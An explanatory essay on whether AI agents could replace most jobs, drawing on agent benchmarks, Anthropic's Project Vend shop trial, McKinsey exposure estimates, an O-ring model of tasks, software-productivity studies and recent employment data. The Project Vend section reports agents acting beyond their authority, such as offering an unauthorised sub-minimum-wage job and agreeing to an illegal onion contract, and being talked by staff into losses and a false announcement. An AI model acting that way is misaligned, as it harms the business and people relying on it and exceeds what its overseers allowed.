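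Even a perfect score on any of the three benchmarks would not mean that AI could replace the people who do the work, because in all of them the agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. Brand and Burnham expect agents that score highly to change these professions much as programming agents have changed software engineering, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them.

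A model that does better than another on long projects can do worse on bounded tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, runs its own version of GDPval and another benchmark made up of multi-week projects with thousands of files. Both use Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the GDPval tasks and about 90 points higher on the multi-week projects. Astra took about half as many turns as Sol on the GDPval tasks, which may be why it did worse on them.

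### A shop run by agents

Managing a business means working without complete instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a single agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. The agent had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a large loss.

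Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that was closer to the teams Miessler and Dasey have in mind. Claudius got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash that set targets and had to approve financial decisions. A third agent, Clothius, designed and sold T-shirts and other merchandise. Claudius also got a customer database, a web browser, a record of what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. The business improved considerably, and weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared.

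Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of its manager, Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the entire price of an item. It rejected over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Some nights, the two agents had long conversations about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that they ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so the supervisor's errors were highly correlated with those of the agent it was checking.

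Two other changes worked better. One was giving Clothius a separate role, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Clothius also made a decent profit on many products. The more important change was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. A single agent could follow the same rule, so this gain came from better scaffolding rather than from having a team.

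The agents still made mistakes that an experienced manager would probably have avoided. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that a large group had voted on a name for the new chief executive, and Claudius then announced that a staff member had been elected to run the business. Both managing agents also agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, and backed out only after someone told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

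People did a lot of the work, including delivering the goods and stocking the shelves. A human had to check every purchase, and staff stepped in when customers got the agents into trouble. The shop was an unusually hard test in one way, because many customers tried to trick the agents. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, reporters found their own ways to get free goods.

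The trial doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, because Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 while it was adding agents, tools and instructions. The customers' behavior also changed, as staff gradually got tired of asking for discounts.

### The missing test

According to the strong version of the claim, better organisation can let an old model do work that otherwise takes a newer one. None of these benchmarks or trials tests this on whole projects or compares a team with a single agent on the same budget, so the evidence on both points is indirect.

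Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 in two kinds of scaffolding. It completed about four projects using typed commands and two using a desktop with a mouse and keyboard, a difference too small to show that either setup works better. Patwardhan and colleagues found that more scaffolding improved scores on GDPval, but GDPval consists of bounded tasks of the kind models already do well.

Results on the Remote Labor Index give a rough idea of how much scaffolding helps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about five projects when the index launched. According to Brand and Burnham, the testers then improved the scaffolding by installing more software and giving agents much more time, and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 completed nine. The new model and the better scaffolding together added only about four projects, so the scaffolding alone probably added very few.

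In the latest round, Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and Fable 5 completed 38, using the same kind of scaffolding. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but mainly because its tokens cost more, so most of the difference in completed projects probably came from the model. The critic agent's effect is harder to assess because the Center for AI Safety, which found the agent especially useful, gives no results without it.

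The missing test is to run Sonnet 4.5 on all 240 projects in the latest setup, which would cost at most $12,000 at $50 each. At the evaluators' original pace of 11.4 minutes per judgement, three people would need about 46 hours each to grade the results. If Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 2% to about 8%, matching Opus 4.8, much of the improvement since the launch would be due to scaffolding. If it stayed near 2%, nearly all of the improvement would be due to the newer models. A further run without the critic, with its share of the budget given to the worker, would show whether two agents do better than one.

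## From capable agents to replaced jobs

Agents that do well on office tasks could still fail to replace most jobs, because many people don't work at a computer and employers rarely hire someone for a single task. Here, a job counts as replaced if the work still gets done but no person holds the position. If one manager with a team of agents takes over the work of ten employees, nine jobs have been replaced, but if the ten keep their positions and work differently, none have. "Most" means more than half of the jobs people hold today. Much of the best data is American, so the United States is the main example.

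### Work that needs a body

When the COVID-19 pandemic closed offices, Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, sorted American occupations by whether people could do them from home. They found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely at home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. They regard 37% as an upper limit, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*

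On this measure, software agents alone can't replace most jobs. Even if they took over every job that people can do from home, they would also have to take over about a fifth of the remaining jobs to replace more than half of all jobs. Poorer countries have a smaller share of jobs that can be done from home, so the claim that software agents could replace most jobs is even harder to defend worldwide.

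The measure is strict because it excludes any job with an essential part that needs a person on site. It excludes a clinic receptionist, for example, who has to greet patients but may spend most of the day on records and bookings. In the McKinsey Global Institute report *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) count hours instead of jobs and find that 65% of American working hours need no physical abilities. If software took over all those hours and employers regrouped the physical work into fewer jobs, more than half of all jobs could disappear, even without robots. But about a third of the nonphysical hours draw on social and emotional skills that Yee and colleagues think are mostly beyond AI. Without those hours, the share of jobs that software could replace is again less than half.

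Robots could in principle make up the difference, but in late 2025 most humanoid robots ran for only two to four hours per charge, and advanced models cost $150,000 to $500,000. Yee and colleagues estimate that the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for large-scale use, a drop of at least two-thirds. The robots also lacked the dexterity for most manual work, and their makers still had to show that they were safe around people. These figures are a year old, and some have probably improved. Machines built for one kind of work, such as driverless vehicles, avoid some of these problems.

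Organising existing models better would do little to close this gap. A language model can plan the order in which a robot cleans a hotel room, but scaffolding can't give the robot better hands or a bigger battery, and finer control of its movements would probably require training new models. The strong version of the claim therefore depends almost entirely on computer-based work.

### What exposure estimates measure

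Yee and colleagues estimate that technology already demonstrated could, in theory, automate 57% of American working hours. They compared what existing machines and software can do, including systems shown only in a laboratory, with the level of skill that each kind of task requires. This table divides up all the hours:

| | No physical abilities needed | Physical abilities needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
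| Technology could do it | 44% | 13% | 57% |
| Technology could not do it | 21% | 22% | 43% |
| Total | 65% | 35% | 100% |

The 57% comes from the more cautious of two expert scenarios, and the other gives 65%. Yee and colleagues stress that neither is a forecast of job losses and that adoption may take decades. They use "agents" for anything that automates nonphysical work, so the 44% includes ordinary software and doesn't measure what language models alone can do. Even if job losses matched the full 44% of hours, agents alone would not replace most jobs.

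Automating half of the hours people work wouldn't necessarily eliminate half of their jobs. Suppose that software can do half of the work of each of ten accountants. Their employer might dismiss five of them, or keep all ten and take on more clients. It might also find that the two halves of the work are so hard to separate that nobody saves much time. Estimates like McKinsey's measure *exposure*, meaning how much of the work a technology could do or help with, and exposure is the same in all three cases.

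Yee and colleagues sorted about 800 occupations by the mix of work they involve. The most automatable groups covered about 40% of jobs, and occupations suited mainly to agents, such as accounting, law and software development, made up 30%. Even in these groups, the researchers expect people to guide the machines and check their work.

They agree with the proponents on one point, that capturing AI's economic value by 2030 may depend less on new breakthroughs than on how companies redesign their workflows. McKinsey advises companies on such redesigns, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Miessler and Dasey say much the same about teams of agents.

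### A job with ten tasks

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. He named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to AI. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply. For a job with ten tasks,

$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_{10},$$

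where $Y$ is the quality of the result and each $q$ is the quality of one task, from 0 to 1.

If a person does all ten tasks at a quality of 0.9, the result is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. If agents take over nine of the tasks and do them at 0.99, while the person still does the tenth at 0.9, the result rises to 0.82. Improving the tenth task by 0.01 then adds 0.009 to the result instead of 0.004, which makes good work on that task more than twice as valuable. The person can also spend the whole week on it, which should improve the work. If the employer instead gave the tenth task to an agent that did it at 0.4, the result would be 0.37, only slightly above the original 0.35.

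This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job. They conclude that exposure estimates overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way.

But even if no agent can do the whole job, an employer may not need as many people to do the tenth task. Suppose that ten employees each need ten hours to complete a case, one hour per task. If agents do nine of the tasks, each case takes only one hour of a person's time, so one employee can handle all the work and nine jobs are lost. If someone has to spend 20 minutes checking each of the nine automated tasks, a case takes four hours, so the firm needs four employees and six jobs are lost.

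To keep all ten employees busy, the firm would have to handle two and a half times as many cases with checking and ten times as many without it. Some kinds of work can grow like this. Yee and colleagues report that the number of American radiologists rose by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024 as AI for reading scans improved, and that the Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while introducing hundreds of AI models. Payroll work is less likely to grow, since a company doesn't need more payslips because they are cheaper to produce.

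The multiplication also assumes that one weak task in ten ruins the whole product. That is true of a legal contract, but many customers would accept a market report with a dull conclusion. Miessler's remark that AI need only replace a bad worker is most convincing for work like the report.

### More code, fewer extra products

Software development is the best place to look for these effects, because programmers adopted agents early and their tools record every step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. This table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

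| Measure | Output with the tools, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage on the way to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights chosen for illustration, the output of one stage is then

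$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $A$ is the code coming in, $H$ is the human effort at that stage, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Releases vary in size, so counting them may understate how much more software the developers produced. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may have benefited more.

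*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company from the inside. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year, and placed no limit on spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025. AI had written about 90% of them. Part of this increase may have had other causes, so the researchers more cautiously estimate that AI made each developer about 1.46 times as productive by this measure.

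The increase left people at the company with less attention for each pull request, as the number per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviewers took over much of the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

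The company's code changes did not obviously get worse, since developers later had to reverse about the same share of them. The changes also grew larger, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so staff weren't simply splitting up their work to meet the target. But He and colleagues have no measure of what the extra code was worth.

The figures also don't show that the company needed fewer programmers. Its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per developer roughly doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of them may have been managers who had rarely done so before. Either way, agents could write nine-tenths of a company's changes without reducing the number of people involved.

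### Employment so far

Data on the whole labour market show little sign of mass replacement. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers per month. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

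Young workers did much worse. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the first group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second ($0.89 / 1.10 \approx 0.81$). The gap was 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

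AI is a plausible cause. The fall is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for remote work and interest rates, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. They suggest that AI competes most directly with textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

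Other findings count against this explanation. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method, according to their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). The researchers describe the results as early signs and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

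The timing also weakens the gap as evidence about agents. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain that began in 2022. The models of that year could not do a junior employee's job. If AI caused the early part of the fall, it probably did so by making existing staff faster or employers cautious about hiring.

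Results from Europe in autumn 2026 are mixed:

- **Germany.** The ifo Institute reported on 9 November that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Total employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 1.8%, while in the least exposed it fell by 6.4%. A shrinking young population and longer education could explain part of the fall.
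- **France.** Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations since late 2022 and by 7.5% in the least exposed, as Bertheau (2026), in *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*, explains. But Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, also found that fewer permanent contracts were ending, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.
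- **The European Union.** Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on people under 30. By Infobae's account of its figures, the rate at which young people started new jobs fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2% to 8.9%. Relative to where it started, the second fall is slightly larger.

Americans who graduated from university in 2026 don't seem to have faced a sudden crisis either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in their unemployment that summer compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work, the kind software could most easily take over.

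In October 2026, the American economy added 165,000 jobs and unemployment was 4.1%, according to The Tribune's *US nonfarm payrolls rise by 165,000 in October* (2026). Professional and business services, which include many occupations exposed to AI, gained 70,000. The whole economy had added an average of only 48,000 jobs a month over the previous twelve months, so the labour market had been weak, but AI was not clearly the cause.

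### Slow adoption or missing capability

Proponents can accept these figures and reply that employers are slow to adopt new technology. Yee and colleagues point out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and that only about one in five companies ran most of their software in the cloud in 2023, more than fifteen years after it became widely available. Nearly half of American workers had used generative AI by 2025, but using a chatbot at work is very different from reorganising a firm's work around agents.

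*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes a similar case, in which the telephone company AT&T replaced human operators with automatic switching. The new equipment was at first profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as service areas grew or the technology improved. One task can delay automation if many other parts of a business depend on it. The case only partly supports the proponents, because AT&T was waiting for better technology as well as a better way to organise the work.

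Change that starts slowly can also speed up. Gans and Goldfarb show that firms may have to automate several tasks at once to benefit, so adoption can come in jumps even if the technology improves smoothly. In the ten-task example, the remaining jobs could disappear quickly once an agent learned to do the tenth task well.

AI could also replace jobs if new firms use it instead of hiring people. A study by He and colleagues found a hint that AI is better suited to newer projects. AI raised the number of pull requests by 44% in code collections started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. New firms would probably be slow to show up in the payroll study, because its main sample follows companies that already existed in 2021. But a wave of successful new software firms should have increased the use of new apps, and that use hadn't risen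 by early 2026 in the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied.

Missing capability must explain part of the shortfall. A customer who buys finished videos from a freelancer could buy them from an agent without reorganising a company. Yet the best agent on the Remote Labor Index produced acceptable work for only 15.8% of projects. Slow adoption better explains the shortfall for self-contained reports and spreadsheets, where models often match professionals on GDPval. Patel guesses that existing AI could eliminate less than 25% of white-collar jobs if progress stopped. If white-collar jobs are roughly the 37% of jobs that people can do from home, that is at most about 9% of all jobs.

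Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different things:

| Test | If adoption is slow | If capability is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using one model for years | It gradually takes over more work | It stops taking over work until a newer model replaces it |
| Look at new firms built around agents | They need far fewer people for the same work | They hire people for the same steps as older firms |
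| Skip human checks on a random sample of low-risk work | Errors stay about the same | Errors increase |

Existing studies conflict on the first test. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains grew with each developer's experience of the tools, from about 1.5 times after three months to 2 times after nine, which suggests slow adoption. But Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools followed the dates of major model releases, which suggests missing capability. He and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations but couldn't, because new models arrived while staff were also using the tools more. When they ran the test on a month with no release, it seemed to show as large an effect as the actual releases.

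On the third test, the company's experience slightly favours slow adoption, because people reviewed far fewer changes and the share later reversed did not rise. But many kinds of defect don't lead to a reversal, and nobody chose at random which changes to leave unreviewed.

A large employer could run a much cleaner experiment by giving some departments each new model as it came out and keeping others on one old model for two years. Both groups would have the same freedom to reorganise and the same help in building teams of agents. If the departments with the old model needed almost as few people as the others by the end, that would be the first good evidence from a real workplace for the strong version of the claim.
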